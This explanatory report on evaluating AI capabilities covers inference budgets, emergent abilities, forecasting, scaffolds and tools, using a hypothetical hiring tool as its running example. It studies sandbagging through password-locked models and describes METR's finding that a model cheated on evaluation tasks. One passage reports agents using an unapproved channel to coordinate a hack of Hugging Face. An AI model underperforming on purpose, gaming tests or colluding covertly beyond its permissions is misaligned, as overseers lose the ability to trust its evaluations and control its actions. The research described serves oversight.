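To explain the pattern, McFadyen and colleagues examined individual tasks on six of the benchmarks. Newer models solved more tasks on all six, and on most of them they improved more on harder tasks. They also solved tasks more consistently on every benchmark except HealthBench, but used fewer tokens per solved task on only four. Newer models therefore differ mainly in being able to complete harder tasks, and a tight budget may stop them before they finish.

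Fixed budgets are most misleading about newer models on tasks that reward long search and checking. The researchers calculated how fast each model's score rose with additional tokens once it had begun to succeed, and compared this with the models' release dates. On a scale where 1 means that every newer model improved faster than every older one and 0 means no relationship, the result was 0.94 for the hacking challenges, 0.6 for FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and close to zero for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench.

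A model's score also depends on how it uses its tokens. Repeated submissions raised scores on all five main benchmarks by 6 to 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 25 points with feedback and only 9 without. The researchers also divided the maximum token budget into ten separate attempts and counted a task as solved if any of them succeeded. On HealthBench, this raised the share of tasks on which a model passed a set threshold from 50% to 78%, although longer attempts had added almost nothing. A score that has stopped rising with one way of using tokens may therefore still rise with another. On FrontierMath, however, some of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with a single long one.

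Readers of published test results often cannot check for any of this. McFadyen and colleagues collected 61 sources that report results on these benchmarks, including developers' documentation and public rankings, and 42 did not state a token limit. When such a source reports a failure, the model may have lacked the ability or run out of tokens. Even the AISI study underestimates what the models can do, because it deliberately used one simple scaffold (the software that manages a model's steps and tools).

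### Abilities locked behind a password

A rising score shows that earlier tests understated the model's ability, but not how much ability remains hidden. To check an elicitation method properly, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they already know. They can create one by training a model to show an ability only when given a password. They can then measure the full ability using the password and test how much of it each method recovers without the password. The experiments also address a concern that a model might deliberately underperform during evaluation.

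Greenblatt and colleagues introduced this design in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained a model to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and a weak model's answers when it did not. Four-fifths of the weak examples included a wrong password, so that the model would learn to give strong answers only for the right one. Fine-tuning reliably recovered the hidden ability, as Le, Tan and Williams-King note in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026).

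For their password experiments, Hofstätter and colleagues also built a more resistant lock through *circuit-breaking*, which disrupts a model's internal processing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability from models with either lock. *Steering*, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs, failed. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the more resistant models. Combining methods improved the results, and the team recommended fine-tuning wherever possible.

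Fine-tuning probably did best because it changes the lock itself. A prompt has to create the conditions that open the lock, and a tester may never find them. Fine-tuning treats every weak answer as an error, so it favours any small change that stops the weak answers, and the model already has the knowledge needed for good ones. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, similarly argues that a model should need few examples to learn a rule as simple as "do not underperform".

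Newer experiments by Le and colleagues complicate this ranking by showing that steering can work if done differently. They compared a model's internal activity with and without the password, found the direction in which the two states differed, and set the model's position along that direction to the value it has with the password. In one model they examined closely, accuracy stayed low until the position had moved about 60% of the way, then rose sharply. This may explain why weaker interventions had failed.

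On eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the method recovered 94% to 101% of the difference between locked and unlocked accuracy, about as much as fine-tuning did. For example, a model that scored 25% when locked and 90% when unlocked would reach about 86% with a recovery of 94%. On password-locked models that Hofstätter's team had released, the method recovered 99% and 94% for two versions of Mistral, but only 44% for Gemma-2-9B. It failed on circuit-broken models, which still did not write coherent text.

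*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) reports full recovery for two types of lock on three models. Its method inserts the internal state a model computes when it reads a password. A wrong password in the same format worked as well as the right one, so these locks were less selective than a real password check. High recovery rates may therefore be partly due to how artificial the locks are.

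*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports a different ranking of methods on locked versions of Mistral. The table gives each method's accuracy in per cent. "Base" is the version before training to follow instructions, and "instruct" is the version after it.

| Method | Password lock, base | Password lock, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
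|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Training only selected internal components | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

With the ordinary password lock, full fine-tuning did much worse than five examples in a prompt, and its results varied widely from run to run. The researchers took their training examples from a general-knowledge test, and better-matched examples might have helped.

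Prompting was also unreliable in a separate experiment, which instructed unlocked models to answer wrongly. Adding five solved examples to the prompt raised one model's score on general-knowledge questions from 27% to 73% but lowered another's from 24% to 16%. Full fine-tuning raised both scores, to 64% and 68% respectively. It therefore remains a sensible choice for testers who can use it, though it can fail.

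All these experiments are easier than the software firm's task. The method of Le and colleagues needs only two to five pairs of examples, but one example in each pair has to show the model unlocked. The firm cannot supply that example for an ability it does not suspect. Redwood Research adds that a real model may underperform for reasons unlike an artificial lock, and that researchers can check recovery only up to a level of ability they have already observed.

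### The effect of scoring rules

Even after careful elicitation, evaluators still have to decide what counts as success. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found how much this can matter when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It estimated the model's *50% time horizon*. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task, measured by the time people would need, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It does not measure how long the model can run.

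The model had cheated in some of its attempts, and METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

- If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the estimate is 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards the cheating attempts, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, the estimate is over 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

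None of these rules is clearly right. A model that cheats has not done the task, so counting the attempt as a success overstates its ability. But the model might have succeeded without cheating, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Discarding the attempt fits Harding and Sharadin's view that only genuine attempts are informative about a capability, but discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several important long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, and also took into account other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

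### When elicitation sets an upper limit

To conclude that a model can do no more than they have elicited, testers need additional assumptions, which Redwood Research sets out in detail.

If the concern is what people could do with a model, the testers have to be at least as capable as those people. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more skill and labour than the lone terrorists it stands in for. No team can match the entire machine learning community, which may keep improving a model once its parameters are public. The limit applies only while the model and its surroundings stay the same, so developers have to test again when better methods appear. The software firm could plausibly match the effort a supermarket's IT department would put into the hiring tool, but would struggle to match the company that made the underlying model.

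If testers rely on fine-tuning, the training has to penalise poor performance, and its tasks have to be similar enough to the test tasks that whatever holds the model back affects both. Fine-tuning can fail simply because good examples are expensive and there may be too few of them, or because people's example answers may be worse than what the model could produce in its own way. On RE-Bench, a benchmark on which people and AI agents attempted the same tasks, the agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the people did, so training them to imitate people might make them worse. Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question".

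When testers cannot justify a firm limit, they can allow a margin. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", introducing protective measures before a model reaches the capability level that people currently consider dangerous. The evidence on inference budgets suggests that the margin should depend on the task, since one that is generous for medical conversations could be far too small for hacking.

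### What ordinary users encounter

The software firm might object that heavy elicitation has little to do with how its customers use the tool. A recruiter runs the hiring tool once per application, never tells it whether a ranking was correct, and will not use 10 million tokens to assess one candidate.

The AISI study offers some support for this objection. Its main results count the best answer a model submitted at any point in an attempt. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the condition without feedback, which is arguably closer to real use, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The researchers also consider feedback on correctness less realistic for open-ended expert questions than for code, which a program can check.

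However, ordinary users can often elicit capabilities by accident. A recruiter who rewords an instruction or asks for a different output format is using the model under conditions that differ from the test, at no cost. Someone with a motive can do much more. One earlier evaluation of The Last Ones allowed budgets of up to 100 million tokens, with costs capped at about $80. AISI adjusts its experiments to the people it is concerned about, because they differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power.

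The two kinds of result suit different parts of the instructions for use. The best evidence for the expected accuracy is a test with the settings the deployer will use, while a test for foreseeable misuse should reflect the effort a motivated person might make. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance over a range of budgets, which would cover both. If the firm published only its best elicited score, the recruiter might trust the tool's everyday rankings too much.

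## Do new abilities appear without warning as models grow?

Some abilities appear abruptly as models grow, at least in the scores that users care about, and researchers can forecast only some of them. An *emergent ability* is one that larger or later models show in tests but smaller or earlier ones do not. If emergent abilities are common, a provider cannot predict what the next model will do by extrapolating from the results of previous ones.

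Developers can predict a larger model's *pre-training loss* fairly well. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The average loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and computation, and researchers call the curves that describe this *scaling laws*. Since 2022, researchers have debated what happens to particular abilities as the average loss falls.

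### The claim of 2022

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of abilities that had shown up only in large models. They plotted test scores against training computation, measured in FLOPs (basic arithmetic operations). On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of computation. Scores then jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, in the version with 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA had a similar jump at 10²³ FLOPs and 68 billion parameters.

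Their other notable curve is for Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing at any size. Its developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested a different design. PaLM, a larger model that Google trained later, beat chance with the same basic design, using 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs of training compute.

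Wei and colleagues did not claim that an ability needs a model of a fixed size, and they expected better data to lower the threshold. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) note, for example, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that LLaMA-13B did better than the much larger GPT-3 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, although LLaMA-13B took less computation to train. A provider therefore cannot assume that a smaller successor will have fewer abilities.

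### How scoring can produce a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came mostly from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task has L steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent of one another. If the model earns credit only when every step is right, then:

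probability of success = p^L

For a task with 20 steps, four successive models might score as follows:

| Accuracy per step | Whole task correct | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | About 1% | 4 |
| 90% | About 12% | 2 |
| 95% | About 36% | 1 |
| 99% | About 82% | 0.2 |

The models improve steadily at the individual steps, but they go from almost never completing the whole task to completing it four times in five. The last four percentage points of accuracy per step add 46 points to the success rate on the whole task.

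Small tests exaggerate the effect because a weak model may not succeed even once. A model with 70% accuracy per step would fail all 100 tasks in a test about 92% of the time.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When they required the exact answer, scores jumped as the models grew. When they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance on exact answers. They also reviewed BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, and found that two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had claimed. One requires an exact match, and the other gives full marks if the option the model rates most probable is correct, and no marks otherwise. They also produced artificial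 "emergent abilities" in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer was already falling in small models whose scores were still flat. But they could not use this to predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

### What the recruiter would notice

An overseer mostly cares about the whole task, so the metric argument is less reassuring to her than to a researcher. Suppose the hiring tool checks references in 20 steps, from finding the right former employer to comparing dates and updating the applicant's file. Nineteen correct steps are of little use to an applicant if the tool contacts the wrong employer. The recruiter sees a function that almost never works with one model but works four times out of five with a later one, so she has to supervise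 it differently. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, make the same point more generally: in many practical and policy settings, the measure that matters may be discontinuous.

Still, the argument is useful to a provider, who can measure accuracy at each step and see progress long before the tool completes a whole task. Any forecast of whole-task success will be rough, because small errors in the estimated accuracy per step compound over many steps. If the software firm expects 95% accuracy per step and the new model achieves 97%, the success rate will be 54% instead of 36%. The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not strictly true. A tool that notices and corrects its own mistakes would do better than the formula predicts.

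### Jumps that remain under smoother metrics

Later research found that some abilities still appear abruptly when measured with continuous metrics. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 language models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, using the same training text, architecture and tokenization. They tested the models on 12 sets of questions in English and Chinese and compared the scores with pre-training loss instead of model size.

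Models with the same loss performed about equally well, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the GSM8K school mathematics problems in English and Chinese), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. At that loss, the model gives the actual next token a probability of roughly 11%, as a geometric average. The 2.2 figure depends on the text and how it is split into tokens, so other developers cannot use it as a general threshold.

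The team then replaced accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The first, the probability that the models gave to the correct option, also started to improve only below the threshold. The second, the Brier score, measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities. It improved earlier, but Du and colleagues point out that a better Brier score does not always mean that a model has improved at the task. Snell and colleagues also found abrupt improvement on MMLU with a metric based on probabilities.

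The 2023 argument therefore explains many, but not all, reported jumps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, reaches the same conclusion. It cites sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal states during training. According to the survey, it is still unresolved which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in the model's internal mechanism.

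### Chance in training

A random *seed* determines a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. Researchers who plot scaling curves usually train one model of each size, so they can't tell how much of a jump in performance is due to the seed.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds at each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that mostly failed. The share of successful models grew gradually with size. Someone who trained only one model of each size would probably see a sudden jump at whichever size the seed happened to succeed. No seed succeeded below a certain size, but that minimum was well below the size at which most seeds succeeded.

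The team could not afford to train large language models hundreds of times, so they took Qwen2.5 models, reset the final layers to random values, and trained each model further on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, 80 times per mixture. With 10% MMLU questions, the 0.5-billion-parameter model's runs split into two groups. One group scored close to zero, and the other scored 25%, the level of guessing, or more. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached about 25% or better in every run. The smaller model's runs still formed two groups when the team measured loss instead of accuracy.

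This experiment is weaker evidence about world knowledge than about answer format. A model that scores near zero on questions with four options isn't naming an option at all, and most of the difference between the groups came from learning to name one. Partly resetting a small model is also a poor substitute for training a large one from scratch. But the results suggest that a developer could train the same design twice on the same data and get models with different abilities. If so, a forecast for an ability near its threshold should be given as a probability.

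### How accurate forecasts are now

In 2024, the best way to predict an ability that no existing model showed was to fine-tune weaker models on it. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning makes an ability appear at a higher pre-training loss, meaning in a less capable model, and that more training examples shift this point further. They described the scores with a bent line:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

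L is the model's pre-training loss, B is the score from guessing, A is the slope, and E is the loss at which the score starts to rise. The researchers measured how E changes with the number of training examples, then extrapolated to the few examples in an ordinary prompt.

Using only versions of OpenLLaMA with 3 billion parameters, the researchers predicted when larger versions would begin to succeed on four benchmarks. Every prediction was within 0.1 nats of the true value (a nat is a unit of loss, about 1.44 bits). The method worked for models trained with up to 4.3 times as much computation on MMLU and 3.9 times on GSM8K, but only 2.3 and 1.9 times on tests of grammar and common sense. A tolerance of 0.1 nats is also fairly generous, because a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in model size. On a hard programming benchmark, the researchers predicted that LLaMA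 2 would begin to succeed 0.15 nats beyond its largest version, which they estimated would require increasing it from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters. They could not check this because no such model existed.

Forecasts for individual tasks were unreliable even when models already had some success. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) showed that average performance over many tasks is predictable, but left single tasks to future work. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined the first paper's 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, jumped, or fell at some point as models improved. The set-up also mattered. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in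 another that differed in details such as the number of answer options.

The most impressive progress since then comes from a method that gives small models help with the test. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, reveal part of a worked solution, for instance the first 30%, and record how often the model then gets the right answer. Small models that score almost zero without help begin to succeed with it, which gives the researchers a trend to extrapolate. They found that more help has much the same effect as a larger model, and combined the two in one formula. In its simplest form, this is:

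accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

C is the model's scale on a logarithmic axis, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The researchers estimate the three β values from small models at all levels of help, then set H to zero and C to the scale of the large model. The full formula adds a minimum and a maximum score.

On GSM8K, AIME (a mathematics competition) and Humanity's Last Exam, hints reduced the median forecasting error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. In one case, a standard scaling law based on two small Qwen2.5 models predicted almost 100% on AIME for the largest model, which scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points. In another case, the researchers used models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs to predict the GSM8K score of a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute. The forecast was within 3 points of the true score, 25.9%. This forecast used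 a variant in which a stronger model, with the solution in its prompt, influences each token the small model writes.

Randomness in training affected these forecasts too. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained most of the small models in the second case with three seeds. Using only the original seed for each size increased the average error from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

Other forecasts start with a model that is already being trained. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) presents a neural network that predicts a model's later scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Its mean absolute error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. That average error is small, but it can hide a large error on a task where the score jumps suddenly. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) uses signs inside the model to predict when *induction heads*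 will form in a training run. These internal components help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. To measure false alarms, the researchers also trained models in which they had blocked this ability. This check is valuable, but induction heads are a much simpler target than an ability such as inferring an illness from a job application.

A forecaster with several related models of different sizes can now predict scores to within a few points on short questions with clear answers. Forecasting with hints also requires a correct worked solution for every question. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest extending their method to agents by replaying part of a successful attempt, but they have not tested this. Their main comparison also excludes cases in which every model in a family scored zero, so it provides little evidence on how often the method would predict an ability that never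 arrives. Providers have no forecasts of comparable quality for long tasks with tools or for abilities that nobody has thought to test.

### Replacing the model in a finished product

Suppose the supplier of the hiring tool's model withdraws that model, and the software firm switches to the successor. The firm then needs to know which statements in its instructions for use are still true, whether or not the switch legally counts as a substantial modification.

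Pre-training loss will probably not help the firm. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on an earlier finding that models with equal loss have equal capabilities, even if their architectures differ, but only if they were pre-trained on the same data. A successor may well be trained on new data, and the supplier may not disclose the data or the loss. The firm also lacks the smaller versions and training records that the forecasting methods use. But it can run its old tests on the new model. The table shows how it could treat each part of the old description.

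| Part of the old description | After the switch |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose, accepted file formats | The firm can keep these, because they are its own decisions. |
| Accuracy, overall and for particular groups | The firm has to measure these again. A better average does not rule out a worse result for one group. |
| Known risks | The firm can use the old list as a set of things to test, but the new model may add risks. |
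| Features that explain a score | The firm can keep the description if the feature still works correctly with the new model. |
| "The tool can do this" | This is likely to remain true, but needs a new test, since performance on some tasks falls as models improve. |
| "The tool cannot do this" | The firm should delete this unless the reason lies outside the model, such as a missing connection to a database. |

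When the model changes, statements about what the tool cannot do are the least safe to keep, because the old failures came from a different model that may have been just below a threshold. The firm can reduce this problem by recording how the old model failed. If it completed 90% of the steps in a 20-step task, a modest improvement could let the new model complete the whole task most of the time. If it always failed at the first step, the new model's performance is much harder to predict, and the firm should also test the new model on every later step.

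Full tests of dangerous abilities with human participants may take months. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a shortcut for minor new versions. Researchers would use older models to estimate how strongly scores on several public benchmarks relate to the additional harm people can do with a model's help. They would then calculate a new version's likely effect from its scores, and run human trials only as spot checks or when the estimate exceeds a set limit. This is a sensible way to decide what to test first, but the formula is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, so it could miss an ability that none of the older models had.

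## How do tools, scaffolds and other agents change what a system can do?

A system can gain abilities without any change to its model. Whether it can look up a fact, send an email or continue yesterday's work depends on the software around the model, which people can change at any time after the model's release.

### Five changes to the hiring tool

Suppose the first version of the hiring tool sends each application to the model once and displays the resulting score. The software firm then adds a scaffold that runs in a loop. The scaffold prompts the model for a plan, carries out the first step, sends the model the result and prompts it for the next step. If a step fails, the scaffold prompts the model to try again.

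Retrying makes a large difference on long tasks, such as the 20-step reference check. If the scaffold catches every mistake and allows one independent retry, accuracy per step rises from 90% to 99%, and success on the whole task rises from about 12% to about 82%. This assumes that a second attempt can repair the mistake, which is true of a wrong date comparison but not of an email sent to the wrong employer.

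Next, the firm adds a memory. A model retains nothing between requests, so anything it appears to remember is text that the scaffold has stored and sends again. With notes from earlier applications, the hiring tool could recognise someone who applied last year, compare the two CVs and find a career break that the newer one leaves out. The memory grows with ordinary use, so the tool's abilities may change even when nobody has touched the software.

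The supermarket chain then connects the hiring tool to the register of forklift licences so it can check whether a licence is still valid. Other connections let the tool take actions, such as writing to applicants.

Connections can also have joint effects that nobody tested. The chain might add web search to let the tool verify former employers, and access to the personnel database to let it store interview times. Each may work as intended when tested separately, but together they would let the tool find an applicant's fundraising page for medical treatment and record the illness in his file. Ten connections form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so the firm is unlikely to test every combination, and it cannot test a connection that the chain adds later.

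Finally, tests of one agent working alone are weak evidence about what several agents can do together. If the chain has another agent that plans shifts and can read sickness records, the hiring tool might get information from it that the firm never intended the tool to have. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a real case from July, in which OpenAI agents used a channel that nobody had approved to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

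The people who make these changes are often not the people who wrote the instructions for use. For the hiring tool, the division might look like this:

| Change | Who can make it | Would the recruiter learn of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and retrying | The software firm in an update, or the model's supplier if its service includes a scaffold | Only if the firm announces it, though she may notice that the tool completes longer tasks |
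| Memory | The firm, or the chain if memory is an optional setting | She may know that the memory exists, but probably not what it contains |
| A new connection | The firm, the chain's IT department, or the recruiter herself if the product allows add-ons | Yes if she added it, otherwise only if someone tells her |
| An untested combination | Often nobody on purpose, because departments add connections one at a time | She may know every connection and still not know what they can do together |
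| Several agents | The chain, or the suppliers of the agents | Probably not, unless her screen shows the messages between agents |

The provider must list the changes it planned in advance, but its instructions cannot describe a connection that the chain's IT department adds two years later. Whether such an addition legally makes the tool a different system is a separate question.

### One model, two scores

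ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another.

The two scaffolds differ in what the model can still use from its earlier work. With the Standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter, which relies on features designed by OpenAI, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. When the record grows too long, the Adapter replaces it with a shorter version, a process called *compaction*.

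The two famous scores also come from different settings for *reasoning effort*, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. The table compares the scaffolds at the same setting and lists the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
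| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Changing the scaffold added about 36 percentage points at maximum reasoning effort and about 80 at low effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the model did better with the Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard scaffold and maximum effort. The Adapter runs were cheaper at every setting, so a larger inference budget does not explain the gain. Where both scaffolds solved a game at the same setting, the Adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

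OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), about the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, explains why memory matters so much in these games. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest messages, so the model lost its early observations.

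OpenAI changed both settings, and the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in attributing a low score to the scaffold, but ARC Prize does not, and its own results for GPT-6 Astra point to the same conclusion.

Both of Astra's scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard scaffold to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and it now reports both results. Comparing scores across scaffolds is a mistake. TNW found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which was measured with the Standard scaffold. A supermarket chain could make the same mistake if it compared the advertised accuracy of two hiring tools tested with different scaffolds.

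ARC Prize tried a third scaffold, PRO-LONG, which lets the model write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then added others for combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. When a system can run code, its tools are hard for an overseer to list in full, because the system can write new ones.

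### How typical are such large effects?

Coding agents provide the most data. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analyses public results on SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software. When the same model appeared with several scaffolds, the median gap between its best and worst scores was 15.6 points. When the same scaffold appeared with several models, the median gap was 12 points. The paper concludes only that the two effects are of similar size, not that scaffolds matter more than models.

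Some of the variation has other causes, since repeated submissions of the same named scaffold and model differed by a median of 5.4 points. In the largest case, three submissions that paired one scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 of 500 tasks. The scaffold had probably changed between submissions under the same name. An overseer who knows only the names of a product and its model would have no warning of such a change.

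The choice of scaffold may matter less for stronger models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% on SWE-bench, depending on the scaffold, while the newer Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. The survey also found that complex scaffolds are not reliably better than simple ones. Removing tools can improve a system too. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a case in which cutting the number of tools from 15 to 2 raised success on a set of agent tasks from 80% to 100%.

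Other comparisons found little or no gain. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's specialised coding products let two of their models complete longer tasks. Neither product outperformed METR's default scaffolds, one of which is a simple loop where the model acts, receives the result and acts again. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compared three models on 642 programming tasks with three scaffolds and reported that the scaffold mainly changed the cost. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 1.3 million with another.

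These findings are easier to reconcile if scaffolds help most when they provide something the model needs and lacks. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the Standard scaffold withheld the model's earlier reasoning. Most coding scaffolds already let a model read files, run commands and see the results, so a more elaborate one can add less. If this explanation is right, the largest jumps in capability will come when someone gives the model something basic it lacked, such as access to a database or a record of its earlier reasoning, which a supermarket's IT department could do in an afternoon.

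A new scaffold can also change which tasks a system solves without improving its overall score, according to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026). The paper also measured how consistently different scaffolds rank the same models, with higher values meaning closer agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, although the second figure is very uncertain (interval 0.004 to 0.577). After an update, the hiring tool might agree with experienced recruiters as often as before but misjudge different applicants, so the recruiter's experience of its past mistakes would be a poor guide to its new ones.

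Safety test results may not carry over to a scaffolded system either. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), the effect of a scaffold varied from benchmark to benchmark. On a control test of factual knowledge about AI, the only significant change was an improvement for one model, so a provider could not have used that test to predict the scaffold's effect on the other benchmarks.

### Scaffolds written by other models

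People no longer have to write scaffolds themselves. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to write scaffolds for a weaker model whose parameters stayed fixed. The tasks came from four benchmarks on understanding what people believe and want. In a typical question, the model must predict where a person will look for an object that someone else moved in their absence.

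Each builder model received instructions, a way to call the weaker model, and 195 sample questions with answers. It could write prompts, sort questions by type, check the format of answers or write programs that solved some questions directly. It tested its scaffold on the sample questions, studied the mistakes and revised the scaffold, usually about five times. The researchers ran the finished scaffold on the full set of 3,900 questions.

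The study comprised 72 runs, with three repeats of each set-up. In 57 of them, the weaker model was GPT-5.4-mini, and its accuracy improved every time:

| Model and scaffold | Average accuracy on the four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini without a scaffold | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.4, a stronger model, without a scaffold | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini with a scaffold it wrote itself | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, average of all 57 runs | 76.3% |
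| GPT-5.4-mini with the best scaffold, written by GPT-5.5 | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini with a scaffold designed by people | 93.9% |

Much of the gain came from moving work out of the model and into ordinary code. Scaffolds that answered more questions by fixed rules tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.72. Scaffolds answered about 94% of questions this way on BigToM, a benchmark which generates its questions from templates, but only about 36% on MuMA-ToM, which involves free-form dialogue. Job applications are closer to free-form text than to templates, so the hiring tool might gain less.

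Even the eight strongest scaffolds struggled with questions about what one person thinks another believes. They answered 99.9% of questions correctly when no such reasoning was needed, but only 70% of those with four layers of belief, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks David believes. Deception lowered accuracy further. The scaffolds also did poorly on some questions that required inferring a person's goal from a series of actions.

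A scaffold can also make a good model worse. In the other 15 runs, the target was Gemini-3.5-flash, which scored 76.1% without a scaffold and 87.1% on average with one. Almost all of the improvement was on BigToM. Accuracy fell in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and benchmark, mostly where the model was already doing well. A provider that judged such an update only by the average would miss these losses.

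### Choosing among many models

A system can also contain several models and a *router*, a program that sends each request to one of them. The software firm or a supplier might add a router to save money, and the recruiter would probably not know which model had ranked a given applicant.

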